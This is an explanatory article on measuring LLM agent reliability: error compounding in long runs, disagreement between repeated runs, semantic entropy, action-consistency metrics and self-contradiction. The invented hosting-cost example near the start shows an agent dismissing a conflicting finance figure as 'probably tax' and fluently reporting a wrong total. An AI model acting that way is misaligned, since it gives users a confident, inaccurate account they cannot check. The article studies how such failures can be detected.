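# Detecting When an LLM Agent's Reasoning Is Becoming Unreliable: Disagreement Between Runs, Self-Contradiction, Low Confidence and Unstable Tool Use

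## What does it mean for an agent to degrade, and what can be observed while it happens?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict the next words, which lets it answer questions, write code and follow instructions. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop. It reads a request, chooses an action, calls a tool (such as a web search or a command that opens a file), reads the result and chooses again, until the task ends. A run is one execution of a task, from the request to the final answer or stop. A trajectory is the ordered record of a run, including the model's reasoning, its actions and the tools' results. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), a large study of agent reliability, writes the actions and observations in a trajectory as $(a_1, o_1, \dots, a_T, o_T)$, where each $a$ is an action and each $o$ is what the agent observed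 afterwards.

An agent can go wrong and keep working, whereas an ordinary program that goes wrong tends to crash or return an error. In an invented example, an office manager asks an agent how much the company spent on cloud hosting in March 2026. The agent lists a folder and finds spreadsheets for March 2025 and March 2026. It opens the 2025 file, adds up the right column and gets $41,200, which is a correct sum from the wrong year. It then searches the company's mail to check this and finds a message in which the finance department gives the March figure as $47,900. The agent writes that the difference is probably tax, searches the mail twice more in nearly the same words, and reports $41,200 in a fluent paragraph. Every call had valid arguments and returned a result, so the log contains no error, and a manager who reads only the final paragraph has no reason to doubt the answer.

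### Degradation and plain inability

Degradation is a loss of reliability relative to what the same agent does at its best. People use the word for several different things.

Errors can build up inside a single run. In the invoice case, the wrong file led to a wrong sum, which led the agent to explain away the finance department's message. *The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026), a small feasibility study of a monitor for agents, classifies an agent at each step as being in one of four states: on track, looping, drifting off the task, or stuck.

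Results can also vary between runs. If the manager sends the same request again, the agent may open the other spreadsheet and answer correctly, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) examines why agents that operate a desktop computer may fail when repeating a task they have already completed. It considers randomness during execution, ambiguous instructions and variation in the agent's behaviour, and finds that reliability depends on both how people specify the task and how much the agent's behaviour varies.

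Drift is slower. It is a change in an agent's behaviour over days or weeks, after a new model version, an edited prompt, a different tool or a shift in the kind of request. An agent that opened the right file all through April and the wrong one in May has drifted. (Khan and Khan's "drifting" happens within one run and is a separate matter.)

An agent can also fail at a task without degrading, because it was never able to do the task. If the company had kept its invoices in a system that the agent cannot open, every run would have failed.

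Repeating a task helps to tell inability from unreliability. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) uses public trajectories from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tool-use tasks that 22 models attempted three times each. Of the 2,286 model-task pairs with three runs, 12.5% always succeeded, 65.0% always failed and 22.5% gave mixed results. Only the mixed pairs show an agent failing at a task it has shown it can do. With only three runs, though, an agent with a one-in-five chance of completing a task will fail every time in about half of cases, so some of the 65.0% probably belong with the mixed pairs.

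Repeated testing usually describes this with pass@1, the chance that one run succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of k runs succeed. Khanal and colleagues cite an earlier result in which GPT-4o scored 61% on simulated retail tasks for a single run and 25% for eight successes out of eight. If the agent had had the same 61% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2% of the time. Its chance of success must therefore have differed a good deal between tasks. It was steady on some and was unreliable or almost always failed on others, so the 61% average describes neither group.

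### Why long runs are fragile

If each step of a run succeeds 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task, the chance of success after $t$ steps is $0.99^t$. This is about 90% after 10 steps and 45% after 80.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round. If $p$ is the accuracy of a single step, the agent completes tasks with probability $s$ up to a length of about

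$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. For even odds of success, 99% accuracy allows 69 steps and 99.9% allows 693. An improvement that would hardly show on a short test makes the workable length ten times greater.

The same idea works with time in place of steps. Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), suggested that an agent might run a constant risk of failure for each minute that a human would need for the task. Such an agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares its probability of success. Under this model, the agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life. The evaluation organisation METR measured a larger gap in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), where the 80% lengths were four to six times shorter than the 50%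 lengths.

Ord has since concluded that the risk of failure per step falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves of success against task length cannot support that conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. If half the tasks carry a 1% risk per step and the other half 10%, the average risk starts at 5.5%. After 20 steps, most of the hard runs have failed and the average risk among the remaining runs is about 2.2%, although no run has become safer. Finding out whether an agent gets worse during a run therefore requires examining the steps within runs.

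The steps within a run are not independent, because earlier errors can make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of common words with a number attached to each, then supplied one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly every model got the first turn right, but even the best model tested this way, the open model Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. Larger models did much better with a long history that was correct, but their size did not protect them from a history full of mistakes. Self-conditioning vanished in Qwen3 "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, so it affects some agents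 but not all.

Lee found a similar pattern in the choice of tools. For each task, he listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used. After a call to a tool not on that list, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the list too. Lee describes this as self-reinforcing, but some of the effect may occur because a run that has adopted an unusual plan keeps using that plan's tools.

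The first steps of a long task can also be harder than the same steps on their own. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B chains of simple arithmetic in which a 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there and in 573 of 800 when it continued. In a follow-up experiment, most of this drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and the request for more steps had little effect. On a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the drop.

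The 45% is the chance that no step goes wrong. Self-conditioning begins only after an error, so it cannot lower that figure, but it makes further errors more likely, so errors cluster in some runs while other runs stay clean. This is mildly encouraging for detection, since a bad run should contain more than one error to notice. Zhao's effect lowers the figure because it makes the first error more likely. Real agents also sometimes notice a mistake and repair it, in which case the simple product underestimates their chance of success.

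### How fast do agents rot?

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of how agents decay as tasks get longer. Mittal tested nine models: six open models with between 1.2 billion and 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and three commercial systems. The tasks were synthetic, so a program could check every answer exactly. In three of the four task families, the agent received a stream of operations and had to keep account balances, follow one variable through a series of assignments, or apply edits to a short string. In the fourth, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each node to find the next one, so it could not plan the route in advance. Task lengths ran from 2 to 32 dependent steps, except for the hidden chain, where the budget ran out after 16. The study covers 10,664 trajectories.

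On the hidden chain, seven of the nine models succeeded every time at two steps, but at sixteen steps the highest success rate was 33%. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time at two and four steps, 87% of the time at eight, and 13% at sixteen. GPT-4o-mini succeeded every time at four steps but only 20% of the time at eight. Testing either model only on four-step tasks would have missed this decline.

Mittal describes success as decaying geometrically, as in the arithmetic above, and a geometric curve fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task family. But success on the hidden chain appears to decay faster than that. Under geometric decay, doubling the length squares the success rate, so Qwen2.5-72B's 87% at eight steps should have fallen to 76% at sixteen, but it fell to 13%. Average accuracy per step also fell within long trajectories, from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last,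 whereas geometric decay would keep it constant. This strengthens Mittal's practical point, because even a careful extrapolation from short tasks would have missed the collapse.

Some of the numbers should be read with caution. The success rates on the hidden chain are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about fifteen trials for each, and one small model appears to improve from 7% at four steps to 33% at sixteen. Mittal also projects success rates for well-known benchmarks from an average per-step accuracy of 0.61, and gets 42% for eight-step tasks. But 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%, so the projections cannot follow from that average and the geometric law alone.

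Mittal attributes the decay to the number of steps, not the length of the text. When he shortened the context (the text the model sees at each step) and kept the number of operations the same, success fell faster with task length. This seems to conflict with Zhao's result, in which longer input caused most of the decline, and with an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, in which removing earlier turns helped non-thinking models. But the three studies changed the context in different ways. Mittal removed part of the agent's own working record, Sinha and colleagues removed past answers that might be wrong, and Zhao added lists of numbers that the early steps did not need. Whether shortening the context helps probably depends on what is removed.

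The kind of task matters at least as much. Khanal and colleagues ran ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, for a total of 23,392 runs. Average success fell from 76% on tasks that take a person five minutes or less to 52% on tasks of two hours or more. Three of the models still succeeded about 80% of the time on the longest tasks, including DeepSeek V3, which succeeded only 27% of the time at sixteen steps on Mittal's hidden chain. With partial credit, scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document processing. Khanal and colleagues note that a document task that takes a person most of an hour may need only four to eight tool calls, so human time is a poor guide to how many chances an agent has to make a mistake.

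Mittal's models are also old or small by the standards of late 2026. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could carry out 2,176 steps of their running-total task in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, while the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, METR's November 2026 update found that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The limit for leading agents is no longer sixteen steps, but a perfect record on short tasks is still little guide to where the limit lies.

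### What can be measured, and how to judge a measurement

While an agent works, nobody has the right answer to compare its output with. A signal is a quantity we can compute without that answer and use to estimate whether a run will fail or has failed. Most of the research covers four families of signal, and the invoice run could have produced all four.

- Disagreement between runs is a difference in answers or actions when the same agent gets the same task several times. Some runs would have reported $41,200 and others $47,900.
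- Self-contradiction is a statement or action that does not square with what the agent said earlier or with what its tools returned, as when it kept its own figure in the face of the finance department's.
- A low-confidence cluster is a stretch of neighbouring words or steps in which the model's confidence is unusually low, perhaps at the choice between the two spreadsheets.
- Tool instability means erratic, repeated or failing calls that do not advance the task, such as the two redundant mail searches; Khanal and colleagues call the extreme form a "meltdown" and look for it in the entropy, or disorder, of recent calls.

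None of these is itself a failure. A good researcher also searches the mail three times on occasion. To be useful, a signal has to be more common in runs that fail than in runs that succeed, and by enough to justify the interruptions. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, 20 of which fail, and a monitor raises an alarm on 24:

| | Run failed | Run succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 8 | 24 |
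| No alarm | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 16 of 24, or 67%. Recall is the share of failures that the monitor catches, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The two can differ widely. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a keyword detector for moments when an agent changes its line of search, and checked it against human annotation. Its precision was 99.93% and its recall 75.91%, so nearly every flag was right, but about a quarter of the changes went unflagged. Plain accuracy is a poor measure because a monitor that never raised an alarm would classify 80 runs correctly, compared with 88 for the monitor in the table.

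Whether it is worse to miss degradation or to interrupt the agent needlessly depends on the use. Khan and Khan designed their monitor to penalize missed degradation more heavily. The opposite choice could be sensible for an agent whose every alarm summons an engineer at night.

Precision also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of runs that fail. The monitor in the table catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of successes. In Li and colleagues' study, 68% of runs failed on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches. At that failure rate, about 94% of the monitor's alarms would be correct. On Khanal and colleagues' shortest tasks, the best models fail about 6% of the time, so only about a third of its alarms would be correct.

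Most signals are scores rather than yes-or-no alarms, and they are commonly evaluated by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the signal ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The 100 runs in the table form 1,600 pairs of one failure and one success. Treated as a two-level score, the alarm gets credit for 1,360 of them, an AUROC of 0.85. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing studies but can make a signal look a little better than it is in practice. The same 0.85 goes with both the 94% and the one alarm in three.

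AUROC also doesn't measure calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. Of the runs in which a well-calibrated agent states 90% confidence, about 90% should succeed. If that agent halved every confidence score, it would become badly calibrated, but its AUROC would stay exactly the same.

A signal can achieve a high AUROC by recognising hard tasks, even if it can't detect a run going wrong. By Lee's counts, about 85% of failed runs came from model-task pairs that failed all three attempts. A signal that only identified difficult tasks would score well on such data. It would help in deciding which tasks to withhold from the agent, but it would not help a manager decide which of two runs on the same request to trust. Lee avoids this problem by comparing successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task, but few measurements of signals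 are this strict.

The remaining measure is lead time, the fraction of a run left when the monitor raises an alarm. An alarm at step 60 of an 80-step run leaves a quarter of the run. Researchers can compute this fraction only after the run ends, because a run at step 20 could end at step 25 or step 80.

Li and colleagues therefore separate detecting a failure once the run is complete from predicting it beforehand. A signal that works for detection may not work for prediction. In their experiments, the agent's stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 at the last step, but no signal did better than 0.60 at the halfway point. Detection at the end can keep a wrong answer from reaching the user or prompt a fresh attempt. Only prediction can avoid the remaining steps or stop the agent before it sends a payment or deletes a file. Comparing final answers across runs can't do this for the runs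 being compared, because they have to finish first.

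## How is disagreement between runs measured, and what does it predict?

If an agent does the same task five times and reports three different totals, we can tell that some of the runs went wrong without knowing the right answer. The hard part is deciding when two runs count as agreeing. Researchers first developed ways to do this for single answers and have since extended them to whole trajectories.

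### Counting meanings instead of wordings

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's sampled answers to a question are spread across groups, where each group holds answers that mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced it for models that answer one question at a time. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used it to detect confident false statements.

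1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that anyone who accepts one must accept the other. A second language model usually makes this judgement.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups. If a share $p_c$ of the answers falls in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c .$$

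Suppose the office manager with the hosting question runs the agent ten times. Six runs give $47,900 in one wording or another, three give $41,200, and one reports that it could not find the figure. The entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten with different meanings give 2.30.

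Without the grouping step, ten differently worded answers would score 2.30 even if they all gave the same figure. Two answers must each entail the other to be grouped together, because a vague answer can follow from two precise ones that conflict. "More than $40,000" follows from $47,900 and from $41,200, so one-way entailment could put a right and a wrong answer in the same group.

The original version weighted each group by the probabilities the model assigned to its answers. Counting answers, as above, needs only the text, so it also works with commercial models whose probabilities are not available. Both methods measure only how much the answers differ, so the result would still be 0.90 if six runs had given the wrong figure and three the right one.

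### Comparing what the runs did

An agent's final message often only reports work it did elsewhere. Two runs can both tell a customer that her booking has changed after moving her to different flights. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, therefore compare the actions as well as the final messages. They take one run as the reference and have the agent repeat the task $m$ times. They reduce each action to its type, which is either the name of the tool or "message to the user", and ignore arguments such as file names.

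In the reference run, $a_1$ is the type of the first action, $S$ is the set of action types used, $q$ is the share of actions of each type, and $\sigma$ is the ordered sequence of types, which has length $T$. A superscript $(j)$ marks the same quantity in repeat $j$. All five measures range from 0 to 1, and higher values mean more agreement.

- First-action consistency is the share of repeats that begin with the same type of action:
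$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[a_1^{(j)} = a_1\right].$$
- Action-set consistency divides the number of types that two runs share by the number that appear in either, and ignores order and repetition:
$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\lvert S \cap S^{(j)}\rvert}{\lvert S \cup S^{(j)}\rvert}.$$
- Action-distribution consistency compares how often each type occurs:
$$1-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathrm{JSD}\left(q, q^{(j)}\right).$$
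JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no type in common.
- Action-edit consistency compares the ordered sequences:
$$1-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\mathrm{ED}\left(\sigma,\sigma^{(j)}\right)}{\max\left(T,T^{(j)}\right)}.$$
ED is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other.
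- The trajectory equivalence rate is the share of repeats that a separate language model judges to have reached the same outcome as the reference run $F$:
$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[F \equiv F^{(j)}\right].$$

In the failed hosting run, the agent's actions were list, open, add, search, search, search, reply. In a second run, the agent opens the right spreadsheet, confirms the total with a single mail search and answers correctly. Its actions are list, open, add, search, reply. Both runs contain the same five types of action, so their action-set consistency is 5/5, or 1. Deleting two searches turns the longer sequence into the shorter, so their action-edit consistency is 1 − 2/7, or 0.71. The decisive difference between the runs was the choice of spreadsheet. A competent judge would give the pair a 0, but none of the four action measures can register this difference because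 the spreadsheet is an argument to an action.

In a third run, the agent goes straight to the mail, finds the finance department's message and answers correctly, using only search and reply. It shares two of five action types with the second run, an overlap of 0.4, and their action-edit consistency is also 0.4. By these measures, the two correct runs are far less alike than the second run and the wrong one.

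Differences in method count as disagreement even when they do no harm, and such harmless differences are common. Lee compared the tools that different models used in successful runs on the Toolathlon tasks. The average overlap, calculated in the same way as action-set consistency, was above 0.6 on 58% of the tasks he could analyse and 0.6 or lower on the other 42%. Runs of a single agent probably vary less than runs of different models, but a single agent may still use either a web search or a direct query to a data service when both work equally well.

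The judged rate avoids both mistakes in principle, but it requires trusting another model. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) instead separates structural consistency, roughly whether an agent calls the same tools, from parametric consistency, roughly whether it gives them the same arguments.

### How well does agreement predict success?

Bouchard and Chauhan tested these measures on 478 tasks. Two hundred came from the multi-turn part of BFCL-v4, a benchmark of tool calling. The rest came from τ²-bench, in which the agent deals with a simulated customer and changes records on the customer's behalf. Of these, 114 were in retail, 50 were for an airline and 114 were in telecommunications. The agent did each task once at temperature 0, where a model picks its most probable next word, and three more times at temperature 0.7, which adds randomness. They checked whether agreement between the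 first run and the three repeats predicted success in the first run.

The five models were GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-7B, both from 2024, and gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3. The two Qwen models and gpt-oss-20b are small, and none of the five is a leading model of late 2026. Their success rates ranged from 5% to 80%, depending on the model and the dataset.

The table gives each measure's lowest and highest AUROC across the 20 combinations of five models and four datasets. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The measure in the first row is related to semantic entropy and uses a small entailment model to estimate how likely the closing messages are to contradict each other.

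| What the runs have to agree on | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Closing message | 0.5 or below | 0.83 |
| First action | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Set of action types | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Distribution of action types | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Sequence of action types | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Outcome, according to a judge | 0.34 | 0.87 |

First-action consistency was close to useless in customer service because the agent usually begins by writing to the customer. Every other measure predicted outcomes well in some settings and worse than guessing in others. Action-set consistency scored 0.85, give or take about 0.08, for MiniMax-M3 in telecommunications. It scored only 0.22 for Qwen2.5-7B on airline tasks, though that figure is based on just ten successful runs. Agreement there was associated with failure, since failed runs can agree with each other.

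Much of the experiment relies on small samples, so many of its results are imprecise. The typical uncertainty was ±0.10 for combinations with at least 20 successes and 20 failures, and ±0.17 for the eight combinations with fewer. GPT-4o mini's judged rate on airline tasks was 0.65, but the 95% interval was 0.46 to 0.81, so it may be no better than guessing. Qwen3.5-9B's rate of 0.87 on the same tasks is much more secure because its interval, 0.73 to 0.98, is well above guessing. Most rankings of one measure over another could change with a new set of tasks.

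Averages over the 20 combinations give a better idea of what to expect. Bouchard and Chauhan report 0.71 for the action measures, 0.69 for the judged rate and 0.60 for closing messages. The 0.71 is somewhat high because it takes the best of four action measures in each combination, while a user would have to choose one in advance. Action-set consistency alone averages about 0.66, which means that a randomly chosen successful run shows more agreement than a randomly chosen failed one about two times in three.

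Failed airline runs tended to be longer. MiniMax-M3, for example, averaged 4.8 tool calls when it succeeded and 11.7 when it failed. For three of the five models on airline tasks, the number of turns or tool calls in the first run predicted failure better than any agreement measure, and counting them requires no repeated runs. Bouchard and Chauhan did not test whether agreement improves the prediction once the count is known, which anyone deciding whether to do extra runs would want to know first.

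Three repeats roughly quadruple the cost of a task, while the judge adds only about $0.002 per task. Fewer repeats give a weaker signal. On the τ²-bench tasks, the average AUROC of the judged rate was 0.63 with one repeat and 0.68 with three, and it was still rising. Benchmarks can repeat a task because they reset their databases between runs, but a deployed agent can't refund the same customer four times, so its repeats would need a copy of the systems it acts on.

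The judge was mostly accurate where its decisions could be checked against the database. Over 1,365 pairs of runs in retail and airline tasks, 88% of the pairs it labeled equivalent were equivalent, and it found 93% of the equivalent pairs. The check left out pairs in which both runs failed, since two failed runs can leave the database in different incorrect states.

Repeating only the next action would take less compute than repeating whole runs, and it would have no side effects because the agent doesn't have to carry out the sampled actions. Bouchard and Chauhan tried this with GPT-4o mini on airline tasks, sampling five possible next actions at each of 647 decision points in the recorded runs. The best AUROC was 0.59, against 0.65 for the judged rate over whole runs. They suggest that whole runs carry extra information about the consequences of an early choice. This is plausible, but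 for the same model and tasks, the four action measures over whole runs scored only 0.50 to 0.56. The experiment had 12 successes among 50 tasks, which is too few to establish whether whole runs are more informative.

The same experiment shows how an agent that usually chooses the same action can still produce runs that differ. The sampled action had the same name as the recorded one 92% of the time, and a run had about 13 decision points. If the choices were independent, about two-thirds of runs would depart from the recorded sequence somewhere, since 0.92 to the thirteenth power is about one-third.

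### Is it only measuring difficulty?

Agents may give more varied answers to hard questions than to easy ones, in which case disagreement between runs would mostly identify hard tasks. The best available test of this is *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026). Mehta gave Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one document. Each model answered every question ten times using three tools: search, retrieve a document, and finish.

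The ten runs followed an average of 2.3 to 4.2 distinct sequences of actions, depending on the model. Models were right 82–87% of the time on questions where they used at most two sequences, and 41–65% of the time where they used four or more. Disagreement predicted whether the most common answer was wrong with an AUROC of 0.78 for Gemini, 0.71 for Llama, 0.69 for GPT-5 and 0.62 for Claude. Mehta picked the best measure for each model after seeing the results, so a measure fixed in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

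Mehta then controlled for difficulty, which he estimated from how often all four models got each question right. This weakened the link between varied behaviour and wrong answers. The correlation between the number of distinct sequences and accuracy was now −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. Mehta explains Claude's result as a ceiling effect: Claude was both consistent and right on about two thirds of the questions, which left little variation to explain. He may be right, but the signal was still least useful for the most accurate of the four agents, which suggests it may also work poorly for stronger ones.

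The control estimates how hard a question is for models in general, but a question can be unusually hard for one model. Even with a perfect control, ten runs on one question would produce a single disagreement score, which can't identify the runs that went wrong.

Agreement on the answer is still useful in practice. When three runs agreed, the answer was right 87–88% of the time for Llama, Claude and GPT-5, compared with 74–82% for a single run. The three runs agreed on 54–62% of the questions. Agreement on the answer gave different information from the way a model searched. For Gemini, agreement raised accuracy only from 72% to 73%, even though the number of distinct action sequences had predicted Gemini's errors better than it predicted any other model's.

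Lee looked for a difference between tasks that an agent always fails and tasks that it sometimes fails. He expected an agent that lacks the ability to take the same wrong path every time, and one that is close to succeeding to vary its path. For each run, he measured how closely the tools used matched the list used in most successful runs, then calculated how much this match varied over the agent's three attempts. The standard deviation was 0.086 where the agent always succeeded, 0.099 where it always failed and 0.109 where its results were mixed. This order fits his hypothesis, but the last two figures are too close to show which kind of failure an individual task involves. Tool use was nearly identical in all three attempts for 25% of the model-task pairs that always failed and 23% of those with mixed results.

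Within the mixed pairs, where the difficulty is the same for every run, Lee found that successful runs matched the list more closely than failed ones by 0.06 on a scale of 0 to 1, a small but statistically reliable difference. A successful run was closer to the list than the average failed run in 60% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A monitor could use the list only on tasks that other agents had already completed. Lee calculates that restarting the third of runs with the poorest match, three quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate from 45% to 54%, but this has not been tested by restarting any runs.

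### Where do runs part company?

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that the wording of two runs of the same task typically differed within the first 1% of their text. The study collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. It used three open models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) with two different sets of surrounding software, and repeated every task ten times in each configuration. For DeepSWE-preview, the median pair of runs first differed at the fifth token (a word or piece of a word).

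Setting the temperature to 0 delayed that first difference to the 56th token but did not remove it. At that setting, the model would make the same choice every time if its calculations were identical. But tiny rounding errors vary with how the hardware divides the work and what other requests it is handling, and they occasionally change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

One such difference determined whether Qwen3-32B solved a task in Django, a framework for building websites. Two runs at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one run wrote a plan to search for a particular class, while the other wrote a plan to check the source code. The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the problem.

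The example shows that a trivial difference can have large consequences, but early divergence is not a warning sign. If nearly all pairs of runs diverge in the first 1%, the successful ones do too. Lee found that even the first choice of tool did not predict success. Runs that began with a tool that most of the agent's other attempts did not start with succeeded 51% of the time, about as often as the rest. Although differences in wording appear immediately, the gap in tool use between successful and failed runs was indistinguishable from zero until at least halfway through.

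Models also differ in how early their runs diverge. In Mehta's experiment, Llama's runs had taken different actions by the second step on half of the questions, compared with 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5. For every model, agreement at that step predicted the final result little better than guessing.

Sampling settings can distort all of these measures. When Mehta first ran Gemini 3 Pro, it took identical actions in more than 99% of runs because the service was not fully applying the temperature setting. After he adjusted a second setting, the average rose to 3.2 distinct action sequences per question. An operator who had not noticed the problem would have mistaken the low disagreement for reliability.

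Lowering the temperature to make runs agree does not necessarily make an agent more reliable, because some agents find solutions partly through randomness. Bjarnason and colleagues found that, with one set of surrounding software, DeepSWE-preview solved 31% of the problems at its recommended temperature and 20% at temperature 0. Devstral-2 did equally well at both settings.

### Asking in different words

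Repeating an identical request shows how an agent's answers vary between runs. Rewording the request also tests whether the answer depends on phrasing. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) changed questions in five ways that should not change the answer. Two changed the wording, by paraphrasing the question or substituting synonyms. The other three changed the presentation, by reordering sentences, altering the layout or adding an irrelevant sentence. They gave ten models about 11,150 variants of 1,530 arithmetic, mathematics and HotpotQA questions, and counted how often the answer differed from the agent's answer to the original.

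Changes in wording altered the answer 19.7 percentage points more often than changes in presentation, after the researchers matched the two kinds for the amount of text changed. Wording changes had the larger effect in 64 of 68 combinations of model, benchmark and setup.

Further checks gave weaker support for this result. Zhang and Guo predicted that the gap would appear for capable models on manageable tasks, and tested this on Qwen2.5-14B, which they had kept out of the main study. In the four combinations where they expected a gap, the average was 1.1 points, compared with 13.0 in the corresponding part of the original data. They present this as confirmation because three of the four gaps were positive and the pooled average is still 10 points, but most of the pooled data are the original data. When a different language model re-examined a sample of the judging decisions, the gap was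 positive in only 20 of 36 combinations. In addition, a model with just 3 billion parameters wrote the paraphrases, and some of them may have changed the question, in which case a different answer was correct.

The study does not report how often answers change when the agent gets exactly the same wording twice. This background rate cancels out when comparing the effects of wording and presentation, but without it we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from rewording. Rewording might be a better test than repetition, because it could expose an agent that repeats a mistake under one phrasing but not under others. However, Zhang and Guo did not test whether questions whose answers change are more likely to be answered incorrectly.

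### Are newer agents more consistent?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. Each model did every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. The tasks were 165 general-assistant problems from GAIA, which involve web browsing and handling files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Accuracy rose a good deal over those two years, but consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a problem, in which case some of their inconsistency is harmless.

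Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* scores the 15 agents between 0.77 and 0.90 for using the same mix of action types in each run, but only between 0.58 and 0.78 for using them in the same order.

To measure whether results were consistent, Rabanser and colleagues calculated the share $\hat p$ of the five runs that succeeded on each task and averaged

$$(2\hat p - 1)^2$$

over the tasks. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. An earlier version of the study used a formula that gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so its lower figures no longer stand. The corrected formula errs a little in the other direction. Five runs cannot split evenly, and an agent with a 50% chance of success would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

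The score also depends on accuracy, because an agent that fails a task on every run counts as consistent on that task. With five runs per task, an agent that succeeds on 80% of runs cannot score below 0.36, however its successes are spread across the tasks, while an agent that succeeds on 50% can score as low as 0.04. Of the 15 agents on Princeton University's tracker, the four most accurate succeed on 75–80% of runs and score between 0.81 and 0.87. The lowest score, 0.55, belongs to an agent that succeeds on 50% of runs. The least accurate agent succeeds on 17% and scores 0.80.

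## Does self-contradiction show that an agent's reasoning has failed?

A contradiction can appear in a single run, whereas measuring disagreement between runs requires several. It shows that at least one of the agent's claims is false, but the final answer may still be right, because the agent may have noticed the conflict and fixed it. An agent can also be wrong without contradicting itself, for example if it correctly adds up the wrong spreadsheet.

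### Four kinds of contradiction

In the hosting example, the agent could contradict itself in four ways:

- Two of its statements conflict. The agent writes that the finance department's figure includes tax, and later writes that it doesn't.
- Its action conflicts with its reasoning. The agent writes that it will open the spreadsheet for March 2026 and then opens the one for March 2025.
- Its belief conflicts with a tool result. The agent still holds that the company spent $41,200 after a mail search has returned a figure of $47,900.
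- Its answer conflicts with the user's constraints. The manager asks for a figure without tax, and the agent reports one with tax.

Some researchers define self-contradiction more narrowly. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of 36 ways agent workflows go wrong, defines contradictory reasoning as an internally inconsistent chain of logic, such as one that asserts both a claim and its negation. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that grade conversations, distinguishes self-contradiction from "instruction forgetting", in which an assistant breaks an instruction the user gave several turns earlier.

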